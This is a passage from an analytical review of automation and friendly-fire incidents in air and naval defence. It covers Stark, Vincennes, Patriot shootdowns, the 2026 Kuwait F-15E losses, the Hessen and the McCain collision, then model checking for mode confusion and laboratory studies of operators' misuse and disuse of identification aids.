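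That belief is enough to explain why the defences were off, and there is no good evidence that earlier false alarms had made the crew distrust them. It is less clear whether concern for Israeli aircraft in the area also contributed. Much less of the Israeli inquiry is public than of the other two, so *Hanit* fits the pattern but adds little detail.

### The trade-off with fratricide

Brindel's explanation for keeping the Phalanx out of automatic mode was incomplete, but he described a real trade-off. A setting that makes a weapon less likely to fire on a friendly aircraft usually leaves the ship more exposed to missiles. Patriot units accepted the same trade-off in 2003 when they put their launchers on standby after the shootdowns began.

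Suppose a captain has to choose one setting for a whole patrol. Counting only lives, automatic fire is the better choice if

p × s × D > n × q × A

On the left, p is the chance of a missile attack on a given day, D is the number of deaths if the gun does not fire, and s is the share of those deaths that automatic fire would prevent. On the right, n is the number of friendly aircraft that come within range each day, q is the chance that the gun destroys any one of them, and A is the number of people aboard each aircraft.

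This example assumes that an attack would kill 37 people, as on *Stark*, that automatic fire would prevent half of those deaths, and that 20 aircraft carrying five people each pass the ship every day. If the gun would destroy one passing aircraft in 100,000, automatic fire is better if the ship can expect attacks more often than about once in 50 years. If it would destroy one in 1,000, attacks would have to be expected more often than about once in six months. A captain is unlikely to know the gun's error rate in a particular stretch of sea well enough to tell these cases apart.

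A captain can also change the setting when an aircraft turns towards the ship, which avoids much of the risk of leaving the gun in automatic all day. This works only if someone notices the turn and the gun's operator is at the console.

Better discrimination between missiles and aircraft would reduce both risks. Industry sources told reporters in 1987 that a crew could program the Phalanx to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket, which would spare helicopters and slow patrol aircraft. But the Los Angeles Times put the Exocet's speed at about 600 miles per hour, which a fast jet can match, so a minimum speed setting alone would not have protected every friendly aircraft.

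Most of the precautions that *Stark*'s crew didn't take would have posed little risk to friendly aircraft. Three days before *Stark* was hit, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. When it was 39 miles away, *Coontz*'s crew radioed it to ask for identification. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the ship, and nobody fired.

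Pressure for restraint may have made such steps seem more provocative than they were. In a 1988 interview that Time reprinted, Brindel said that an American warship had come close to shooting down an Iranian Boeing 747 full of pilgrims in about 1985. He said the Navy had repeatedly reminded every commander in the Gulf of the episode, and that defence officials had urged extreme restraint. The Navy could not immediately confirm the near miss, and Brindel, who had left the service in disgrace, had an obvious motive for telling the story. The written rules, which included the statement "we do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", gave him more freedom than he implied.

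The Navy modified those rules after the attack on *Stark*. Less than 14 months later, *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in the same region. Brindel thought that *Stark*'s fate had probably influenced Captain Rogers, and Admiral Crowe, in his comments in the US Department of Defense report on *Vincennes*, included *Stark* among the incidents in the background to the shootdown. The influence is plausible, since Rogers knew what had happened to a captain who waited. But he was also fighting gunboats and hearing false reports of a diving fighter, and he might have fired even if *Stark* had never been hit.

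## What accident inquiries can and cannot prove

Accident inquiries record what crews did when they believed a missile would kill them within a minute, a belief no experimenter can create. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The *Vincennes* tapes, for example, prove that a trained operator in a real battle can report an aircraft as diving while his own console shows it climbing.

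Inquiries are much weaker evidence of how often this happens or whether automation makes it more likely, because they almost never record how often crews defer to the machine in engagements that end well. Suppose investigators examine ten shootdowns and find that the crew deferred in nine. If crews also defer in 90% of the engagements that end well, deference is no more common in the shootdowns.

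### Why inquiries are a biased sample

Investigators nearly always choose a case because it ended badly. *Stark*'s Phalanx gun was in stand-by when the Exocets hit. An inquiry into one ship cannot show how many other American ships in the Gulf had their guns in stand-by on days when no missile came, so it cannot show whether *Stark*'s crew was unusually careless or typical.

Hindsight also makes the true warnings stand out from the rest. The Condor report that preceded the attack on *Sheffield* looks decisive now, but the people who heard it had already heard several such reports about aircraft that turned out to be Sea Harriers. Evidence gathered before an accident partly guards against this bias. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses a GAO review of weapons testing that appeared three weeks after *Vincennes* shot down the airliner but drew on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988.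 GAO found that crews in the Aegis trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the test threats. The evidence of weak testing therefore predates the shootdown, but this doesn't mean that anyone foresaw a misread altitude.

Cases in which crews relied on automation successfully mostly go uncounted, as do near misses. The battery that destroyed the Tornado had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, but no board examined how carefully its crew had checked the system's label for that missile. An F-16 pilot quoted by Ding said Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis", but there seems to be no public count of those locks.

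Even the known cases are too few to give a stable rate of friendly fire. Ding puts it at 25% of Patriot's engagements in 2003 and Hawley at 18%, apparently because Ding counts the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired. If the 11 engagements in Hawley's figure were independent, the two errors among them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the long-run rate.

Key data may be missing or secret. The US Army classified its boards' reports on the 2003 shootdowns, and published accounts still disagree about whether anyone decided to fire on the F/A-18. Hawley's version describes a case of mode confusion. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report in which the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", which would be a clear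 case of automation bias.

The investigating body may also have an interest in where the blame falls. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Fogarty report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He argues that the military operators who usually sit on such boards want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. He bases this on an interview with one expert on military accidents. Fogarty did recommend looking at a change to the identification equipment, so the inquiry did not entirely avoid questions of design.

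The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, is better evidence. The Navy initially blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, later concluded that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. A later Navy review also criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators, so military inquiries can find fault with design too.

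### Has human control eroded?

To get past the limits of single inquiries, some researchers study many systems or several decades at once. For *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) drew on their catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and analysed well-known failures, including Iran Air Flight 655. Bode (2021) writes in a summary of the report that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific decisions to use force. Part of the concern is that if governments accept what air-defence operators do now as adequate control, they may accept the same for future autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK, which collaborated on the report, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences.

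Hawley's history of Patriot, in which 25 years of upgrades turned operators into supervisors, fits this argument well. A general decline in human control is harder to establish. The catalogue describes what systems can do, not how crews use them. Human control is also most likely to have been poor in cases that ended in failure, so it would look weak in a set of failures even if it had not declined overall.

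To show that control has eroded, Bode and Watts would need to apply the same measure of control to successful and failed engagements from several dates. They could use the share of engagements in which the operator had enough time to check the system's label and some evidence independent of it.

Human control has also increased in some respects. According to Brookings, the US Army's manual now requires Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, so the rule would not have covered the Tornado, which the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile. Bode and Watts could reasonably say that pressing a button is not meaningful control if the operator knows only what the machine displays. But they would then need to define "meaningful"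 before looking at the cases, or almost any engagement could count as evidence that control has eroded.

### Was the software to blame?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks for earlier causes in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays and misses faults that early users would have found. Known faults also stay in place because fixing them would cost too much, and the crew then takes the blame for errors that the design made likely.

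Two older theories compete with this one. According to "normal accidents" theory, accidents are inevitable in complex systems where trouble spreads quickly. According to research on "high reliability organisations", good training and culture can prevent most of them. Ding chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate these theories and traced each one back to decisions about the software.

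His clearest example is a Patriot failure in 1991. A timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran, and a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

For the *Vincennes* case, Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis at RCA in the mid-1970s and had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he remembers screaming at his boss about it. Without that indicator, operators had to calculate the change themselves from readings taken at different times. Jaffe says the Navy's contribution to the software requirements was to review a document and attend one meeting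 of a few hours.

This connects the missing indicator to the development process fairly well, although it relies on one man's memory of an argument almost 50 years earlier. Ding also reports in a footnote that Jaffe's managers had some valid objections. Space on the display was limited, more information might have overloaded the operators, and the width of the radar beam could have distorted the calculation.

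It is less clear that the indicator would have saved the airliner. It might have corrected the petty officer who was reporting a dive, especially if he had confused range with height. It would probably not have helped Rogers's air-defence adviser, who testified that he reacted to people rather than data. Researchers could test the indicator's likely effect by replaying the recorded tracks to trained operators with and without it.

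Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Alpha battery's officers are a possible counterexample. If Riggs's anonymous sources are right, the officers examined the flight data and held their fire.

The biggest problem with Ding's argument is that it lacks a comparison group. Waterfall development was typical of military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never fired on a friendly aircraft. Waterfall development cannot by itself explain why one crew made a fatal error and another crew with the same equipment did not.

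Ding offers one success as a contrast. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, developed its flight-planning tool with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. But this was a single 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that a failure would have had different consequences from those in his other cases. A planning error might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, while a software error in Patriot can cause the system to shoot down an aircraft.

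To show that the development process affects accident rates, Ding would need to compare similar weapons developed in both ways and count accidents per engagement or hour of use. He notes that the military is moving Aegis to more continuous software development, which may eventually allow a comparison of the same weapon before and after the change.

### Misidentification by a pilot: Kuwait, 2026

A friendly-fire incident that involved no automated engagement system is a useful control for the Patriot and Aegis cases. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and reported that all six crew members ejected safely.

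Early rumours blamed a Patriot battery for the incident in Kuwait. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) called this the general consensus and used the incident to warn about AI in weapons, although it also mentioned reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

The fighter explanation now looks much more likely. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Video described in The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) appears to show an F/A-18 attacking an F-15E at close range. A former F/A-18 pilot told the outlet he could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

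Later reports have added little about the cause. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, described the F/A-18 account as still uncorroborated in June. The Iranian pilots said their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis, but they were speaking on state television and had an obvious reason to claim credit. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets simply as destroyed by friendly fire.

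If the press reports are right, one pilot misidentified three friendly aircraft, and no automated engagement system chose the targets. In a better-established case from 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. Investigators who find a misidentification in an automated battery therefore cannot assume that the automation caused it.

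The control is imperfect because a fighter has automation too. An F/A-18's IFF automatically queries radar tracks, and the aircraft's weapon system can point a missile's seeker at a track and display a cue to shoot. The incident also does not show whether pilots misidentify aircraft more or less often than missile crews do.

Friendly fire involving aircraft has continued since. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

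### A wrong decision without a shootdown: the Hessen, 2024

The German frigate *Hessen* made the same kind of mistake as *Gettysburg* but destroyed nothing. On the evening of 26 February 2024, its crew detected a drone over the Red Sea that it could not identify. The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* reports that the crew tried without success to find out from American forces what it was, then fired two missiles. The target was an American MQ-9 Reaper with its IFF transponder switched off, reportedly on a separate counter-terrorism mission. Both missiles failed for technical reasons.

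The German frigate Hessen was operating under a European Union mandate, outside the command and communications structure of the American-led mission, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. CIMSEC's later *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen's Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone* argues that more sophisticated equipment could have recognised the Reaper by its electromagnetic signature. The German navy had been trying to close this gap since 2006, and the radar upgrade will not be complete before 2027. Ding would probably recognise a known weakness that nobody fixed, but CIMSEC blames tight budgets and the priority given to operations such as Afghanistan, not waterfall development.

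Because the missiles failed, a count of shootdowns would leave out this incident, even though the crew's decision was just as wrong as if they had worked. Such a count therefore partly measures how reliable the missiles are. It is also doubtful that this was overtrust, because none of these accounts describes the crew accepting a "hostile" label. The crew fired knowing they had not identified the drone.

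### Records that would give a rate

To compute rates of overtrust and disuse, analysts would need records of ordinary engagements and of times when crews held their fire. The table gives an invented example of such records for 1,000 tracks that a system labelled as missiles.

| | Crew fired | Crew held fire |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 940 | 20 |
| Label wrong | 12 | 28 |

These crews followed 12 of the 40 wrong labels, or 30%, and rejected 20 of the 960 correct ones, or about 2%. Accident investigators would see only the 12 friendly aircraft that crews fired on and the 20 missiles they let through, or fewer if some shots missed. Someone who studied only the 12 shots at friendly aircraft would conclude that crews always follow the machine, although the crews caught 70% of its errors.

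Some of those 12 shots may have been sensible. To judge them, analysts would need to know how much time the crew had, what other evidence was available, and what the crew thought before seeing the label. The records should also show the control settings, which displays the crew used, whether IFF and the data links were working, and what the object turned out to be.

Analysts would also need to know about real missiles that the system never labelled, or they would miss errors of omission. To compare weapons, they would need to know how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles came within range of each weapon.

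Much of this is technically feasible, as the *Vincennes* tapes show, if the recorders work. The object's true identity would often be the hardest thing to record, because an aircraft or missile that a crew leaves alone may fly on without anyone learning what it was.

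## Formal analysis: finding mode confusion in an interface

Analysts can look for mode confusion while a weapon's controls are still a design. Records of engagements build up only once the weapon is in service, and by then a mistake may already have killed someone. Analysts examine how the machine responds to each command in each mode, and they can use a computer to try the commands in every possible order.

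### Design features that invite mode errors

Much of the early evidence came from airliners. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted take-off. Thirteen did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines' thrust. Three could explain the modes but failed to use that knowledge during the simulation. Only four managed the automation correctly, and one of those said he was just following the standard procedure.

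Sarter and Woods argued that such mode errors are more likely with cockpit automation than with simpler devices, because the automation also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. They cited the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. Three actions could start the aircraft's "open descent" mode, which set the engines to idle and ignored any altitude limits the pilots had programmed. One was selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The pilot apparently did this without expecting a mode change, and the crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

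Nancy Leveson, whose accident method McCarthy applied to the Tornado shootdown, drew up a list of six design features that invite these errors. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give the list:

- ambiguous interfaces, where one display or control has different meanings in different modes
- inconsistent behaviour, where similar situations call for different actions
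- indirect mode changes, which the machine makes without a command
- limits on the operator's authority, where the machine refuses or overrides a command
- unintended side effects of a command
- lack of appropriate feedback

Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked in Leveson's group at MIT, looked for these features in a flight-management system loosely based on that of the MD-11 airliner. If the aircraft descended too fast, the computer stopped the descent and entered an overspeed mode, but the cockpit's mode display did not change. They also found that similar messages required different responses from the pilot. At five knots above the target speed, the pilot saw a message to add drag and had to apply the speed brakes. At five knots below it, the pilot saw a message to reduce drag but did not need to do anything. The researchers made up much of the system's logic because they did not know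 the real design, so these are not findings about the MD-11.

A list like this identifies parts of a design that need closer examination. But many indirect mode changes are harmless, and an analyst cannot tell from the list which sequence of events will cause problems.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's belief

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a way to find those sequences. The analyst writes the machine down as a *finite state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the rules for moving between them. The analyst then writes a second, usually simpler, one for what the operator believes. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state the two can reach, feeds both the same events and searches for a sequence after which their states no longer match.

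People are bad at foreseeing combinations, which is the argument for an exhaustive search. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu note in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that failures are hard to anticipate when they come from unexpected interactions between a system's parts, including its operators. Test pilots behave more like real pilots than a state machine does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

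Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One captain had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. Setting 5,000 feet on the control panel armed "altitude capture", which makes the autopilot level off at that height. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to change the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and because the capture was already disarmed, nothing limited the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it could have met other traffic.

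Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: which of four vertical modes it was in, and whether the capture was armed. The pilot's belief needed only one variable. In the pilot's mind, capture is on from the moment the pilot arms it until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot turns it off. Belief and machine agree when

pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed, or the autopilot is levelling off)

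The program found a disagreement after three events: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb. The search took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

Rushby already knew about this problem, so finding it again is weak evidence that the method can find unknown ones. His attempt to repair the design is more persuasive. Leveson and Everett Palmer, the NASA researcher who reported the incident, had analysed the same problem by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby made this change, the program found that selecting "altitude hold" on the way up would disarm the capture while the pilot still believed it was on. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but had not reported this one.

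Rushby corrected this flaw, and the program found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button again after the aircraft had begun to level off, the pilot would think capture was off, but the aircraft would still level off. After Rushby made the system ignore the button at that stage, the program explored all seven remaining states and found no disagreement. These were flaws in a simplified design, and Rushby did not know whether it matched the real autopilot.

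He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip to the wrong value at any moment. A light showing whether the capture was armed solved the problem, as long as the pilot checked it before every action, which is demanding. In the simulator, the cockpit display did change to show that the capture was no longer armed, but only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel.

### A worked example: the launcher that fires when made ready

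The same method works on an invented missile battery. Its engagement mode is semi-automatic or automatic, its launcher is on standby or ready, and a hostile track is present or absent, which gives eight states. The operator believes that "ready" only prepares the launcher and that a missile is fired only when someone orders it. This mental model leaves out the engagement mode, so it has only four states, one for each row of the table.

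| Launcher and track | What the battery does in semi-automatic mode | What the battery does in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby, no hostile track | Waits | Waits |
| Standby, hostile track | Waits | Waits |
| Ready, no hostile track | Waits | Waits |
| Ready, hostile track | Waits for the command to fire | **Fires** |

The operator's belief is right in seven of the eight states. Starting from semi-automatic mode, with the launcher on standby and no hostile track, the model checker finds a way to the eighth:

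| Event | State afterwards | What the battery does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selects automatic | Automatic, standby, no track | Waits | Waits |
| Hostile track appears | Automatic, standby, hostile track | Waits | Waits |
| Operator orders "ready" | Automatic, ready, hostile track | **Fires** | Waits |

No shorter path exists, because all three conditions have to change. They can change in six orders, and all six end in an unexpected launch. In two of them, the command to make the launcher ready triggers the launch, as may have happened with the F/A-18 at Karbala. A tester who started from the same state and changed only two conditions would see nothing wrong.

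One remedy is a sign next to the launcher control that displays "will fire without command" whenever the battery is in automatic mode. An operator who reads it before each action has a mental model with eight states that match the battery's own, and the search finds no case where the battery surprises the operator. A model with fewer states would not be enough, because for any two of the eight states, some series of events makes the battery fire from one and not from the other. The sign does not help if the officer giving the order is in a different shelter.

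The other remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents a dangerous combination of settings. Suppose moving the launcher from standby to ready always returns the battery to semi-automatic mode. The sequence in the table now ends with the battery waiting for a command. But the model checker finds that an operator who makes the launcher ready and then selects automatic can still get an unexpected launch. The designer therefore adds a message saying that the battery will now fire by itself, and the operator must confirm it before selecting automatic with the launcher ready.

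That solves the problem but creates a new one, which arises after a sequence of five events. The operator makes the launcher ready, selects automatic and confirms the message, puts the launcher on standby, and makes it ready again. When a hostile track then appears, the operator remembers confirming the message and expects the battery to fire, but making the launcher ready again has returned the battery to semi-automatic mode. This design could therefore let a missile through, whereas the original could have killed a friendly pilot. A spoken announcement whenever the battery returns to semi-automatic mode would remove the surprise, provided the operator hears it.

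Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann proposed general criteria for an adequate interface, which rule out three kinds of mismatch. In an *error state*, the interface indicates one mode while the machine is in another. In a *restricting state*, the operator can trigger a change that is missing from their model of the machine, such as a launch on the order "ready". In an *augmenting state*, the operator's model includes a change that the machine will not make, such as the automatic launch after the interlock has cancelled it. Rushby cites their analysis of an autopilot then in use, whose pilots could not accurately predict what some of their actions would do.

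### The GPS receiver in Afghanistan, 2001

In December 2001, an American air controller north of Kandahar used a hand-held GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position. *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) reports that he first calculated them in minutes and seconds for a Navy jet, then in the decimal degrees that a B-52 crew needed. The battery died after he recorded the second result. When he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own position, and he passed those coordinates to the bomber. A 2,000-pound bomb hit an American and Afghan command post, killing three American and five Afghan soldiers.

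Loeb's account in the Washington Post relies on one unnamed defence official, and Central Command had not yet released its investigation. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) took the same explanation from the Post a day later, so it adds no independent support.

If the official was right, a model of this failure needs only two states, one in which the screen shows the target's position and one in which it shows the receiver's own. The controller believed that changing the battery would leave the target on the screen. A model checker would find the mismatch between that belief and the display after a single event, but only if the analyst had included a battery change among the possible events. An analyst studying how to calculate coordinates might well have left it out.

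The official wanted better training on what the receiver did after a battery change. A redesign would probably have been more reliable, because it would not have depended on a soldier remembering an obscure fact during a battle. The receiver could have started with a blank screen, or labelled the coordinates "own position".

### The steering of USS John S. McCain, 2017

Early on 21 August 2017, the captain of the destroyer *John S. McCain* saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the engines at once. He ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the neighbouring console. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering to that console as well. They also unlinked the throttles for the two propeller shafts, so that moving one no longer moved the other.

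Someone on board could have steered the ship at any time, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the National Transportation Safety Board's summary of the investigation. But the crew thought the ship had lost steering. The mismatched throttles produced uneven thrust, and the emergency steering station at the stern briefly applied left rudder. Together with the crew's failure to hold course, this took the destroyer into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The collision killed ten people and injured 48 others.

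The transfer was possible because the steering system was in "backup manual" mode, which switched off an interlock against accidental transfers. A formal model would represent the helmsman's belief that steering stays at his console until he gives it up. In backup manual mode, someone at another console could take it with a single action. An analyst who compared the helmsman's belief with the system's behavior would have found the problem.

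The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. It also found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between consoles. A model checker could have shown that steering control could move between consoles without the helmsman's consent, but not how much a better-trained crew would have reduced the danger.

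In 2019 the Navy decided to replace the touchscreen controls on its destroyers with physical ones, which sailors had preferred in a survey. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said the Navy had made the helm controls "just overly complex", according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. Physical throttles make it easier to see and feel how the engines are set, but they would not by themselves restore the safeguard that backup manual mode removed.

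### What a model leaves out

The number of states grows very quickly, a problem known as *state explosion*. Take a Patriot battery with eight launchers, each on standby or ready, two settings each for identification and engagement, and three possible weapons control statuses:

2⁸ × 2 × 2 × 3 = 3,072 states

That is easy to search. But if 50 tracks each carry one of four identity labels, the labels alone can be combined in 4⁵⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Rushby reported that programs could routinely examine tens of millions of states one by one, and often vastly more by handling them in groups. Analysts also simplify the model. For the launcher problem, they could record only whether the battery may engage at least one of the 50 tracks. This keeps the search small, but it also hides any confusion between two tracks. A model with only one aircraft could not reproduce the misattributed transponder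 reply on *Vincennes*.

After an accident, an analyst knows which mistaken operator belief to test, but before an accident, the analyst has to guess. Rushby suggests deriving beliefs from training manuals, which has the advantage that any surprise the search finds could affect everyone who learned from the manual. When Rodriguez and colleagues compared a user model based on a pilot's guide with their system's specification, the two gave different conditions for starting an early descent. But crews also learn shortcuts from one another that no manual contains, so a search that finds no disagreement rules out surprises only for the beliefs and events that the analyst included. Rushby describes the method as a way of finding faults, not of proving that there are none.

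Operators can also make mistakes when their beliefs about the system are correct. Rushby's method does not cover operators who fail to recall the right model or have too much to attend to, which was the problem for the three pilots who understood the modes but did not apply that knowledge. The method also would not have caught the false altitude reports on *Vincennes*, because the display was accurate.

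Teamwork is even harder to model because each person may believe something different. To model the Karbala shootdown, an analyst would have needed one model for the tactical director, another for the battery's crew, and an account of what each told the other. Rushby proposed extending the method to several operators but did not do so in his paper.

Later work tries to fill some of these gaps. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with simulations of pilots and automation acting over time. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts Leveson's hazard analysis, in which analysts work out how an operator's mistaken belief could lead to a harmful action. This method avoids listing every state, but the result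 depends more on the analysts' judgement.

The launcher problem is no harder to find when the console uses a learned classifier, because an analyst can treat the classifier's output as an event that may happen at any time, like the appearance of the hostile track in the worked example. The search then covers everything the console might do with a "missile" label, whether the label is right or wrong. The analyst cannot learn from this search how often the label is wrong, or whether an operator who has seen 50 correct labels will still check the next one.

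## Laboratory experiments with target-identification aids

In a typical experiment, people search for a soldier, a tank or a mine using an aid that sometimes errs. The experimenter compares their mistakes when the aid is right with their mistakes when it is wrong. Unlike an accident investigator, the experimenter decides which of the aid's labels are wrong, and so can test whether people will check the next label after 50 correct ones.

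### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier, and each stayed on the screen for about three-quarters of a second. Some students worked alone. The others then saw the output of a "contrast detector", which displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The detector was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew how accurate theirs was. Students could take as long as they liked to answer, and the instructions described missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there as equally serious errors.

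The students scored .27 for misuse and .13 for disuse, a large gap by the usual standards of psychology. The reported F statistic of 31.43 corresponds to a partial η² of about 0.33, so whether the aid was right or wrong accounted for about a third of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain.

Both scores take account of the students' confidence rather than just the share of wrong answers. The students rated their confidence on a five-point scale, so the researchers could rank each student's slides from "surely a soldier" to "surely empty". The framework report by Dzindolet and colleagues defines the error score as one minus the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a student rates a random empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier than a random slide that does contain one, and guessing gives .5. The misuse score covers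 only the slides on which the aid was wrong, and the disuse score only those on which it was right.

A student who always copied the aid would score close to 1 for misuse and 0 for disuse, while one who ignored it would score about the same on both, unless the aid erred mostly on difficult slides. Scores of .27 and .13 are much closer to the second pattern. They do not prove overtrust, because even an ideal student would give some weight to a detector that is right 90% of the time, and so would err more often when the detector is wrong. The students did not rely more on the more reliable aids, which is better evidence of poor calibration, because an ideal student would have relied far more on the 90% aid than on the 60% one.

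A higher misuse score also does not mean that misuse caused more mistakes. The table applies the two scores to 226 slides as if they were ordinary error rates, which is only roughly right.

| Aid is right | Slides with wrong advice | Mistakes on those slides | Slides with right advice | Mistakes on those slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | 6 | 203 | 26 |
| 75% | 57 | 15 | 170 | 22 |
| 60% | 90 | 24 | 136 | 18 |

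With the best aid, students would make about four times as many mistakes by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice (misuse). Misuse would cause more of the mistakes only if the aid were right less than about 68% of the time.

The framework report also describes experiments from 1999 that found disuse. Students viewed 200 of the slides but saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. Some then learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their pay, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

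Dzindolet and colleagues think timing explains the difference, because advice that comes first can replace a person's own search. That is plausible, but they call the evidence indirect. The experiments also measured different things, namely mistakes on each slide in one case and a single choice about pay in the other.

Students also lost little money through disuse. If a student erred on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%, choosing to be paid for their own performance instead of the detector's cost the student 50 cents on average. One student wrote that it seemed fairer to be paid for one's own performance, and a student could reject the detector for that reason without misjudging it.

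### Trust after people see an aid err

Before starting, students in the 1999 experiments expected the detector to make only about 14 errors in 200 slides, although they had been warned in the instructions that it was imperfect. An aid that is right 75% of the time would make 50 errors.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of how trust in an automated detector changed among students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students trusted the detector at first. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the detector was unreliable, which is unsurprising because a person can know why a detector errs without knowing how often it does.

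The kind of error an aid makes also matters. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 students and online workers to click on tanks in computer-generated grassland. An aid marked the tanks with icons, and its reliability varied from 25% to 100%. One group's aid left some tanks unmarked, while the other's put tank icons over houses.

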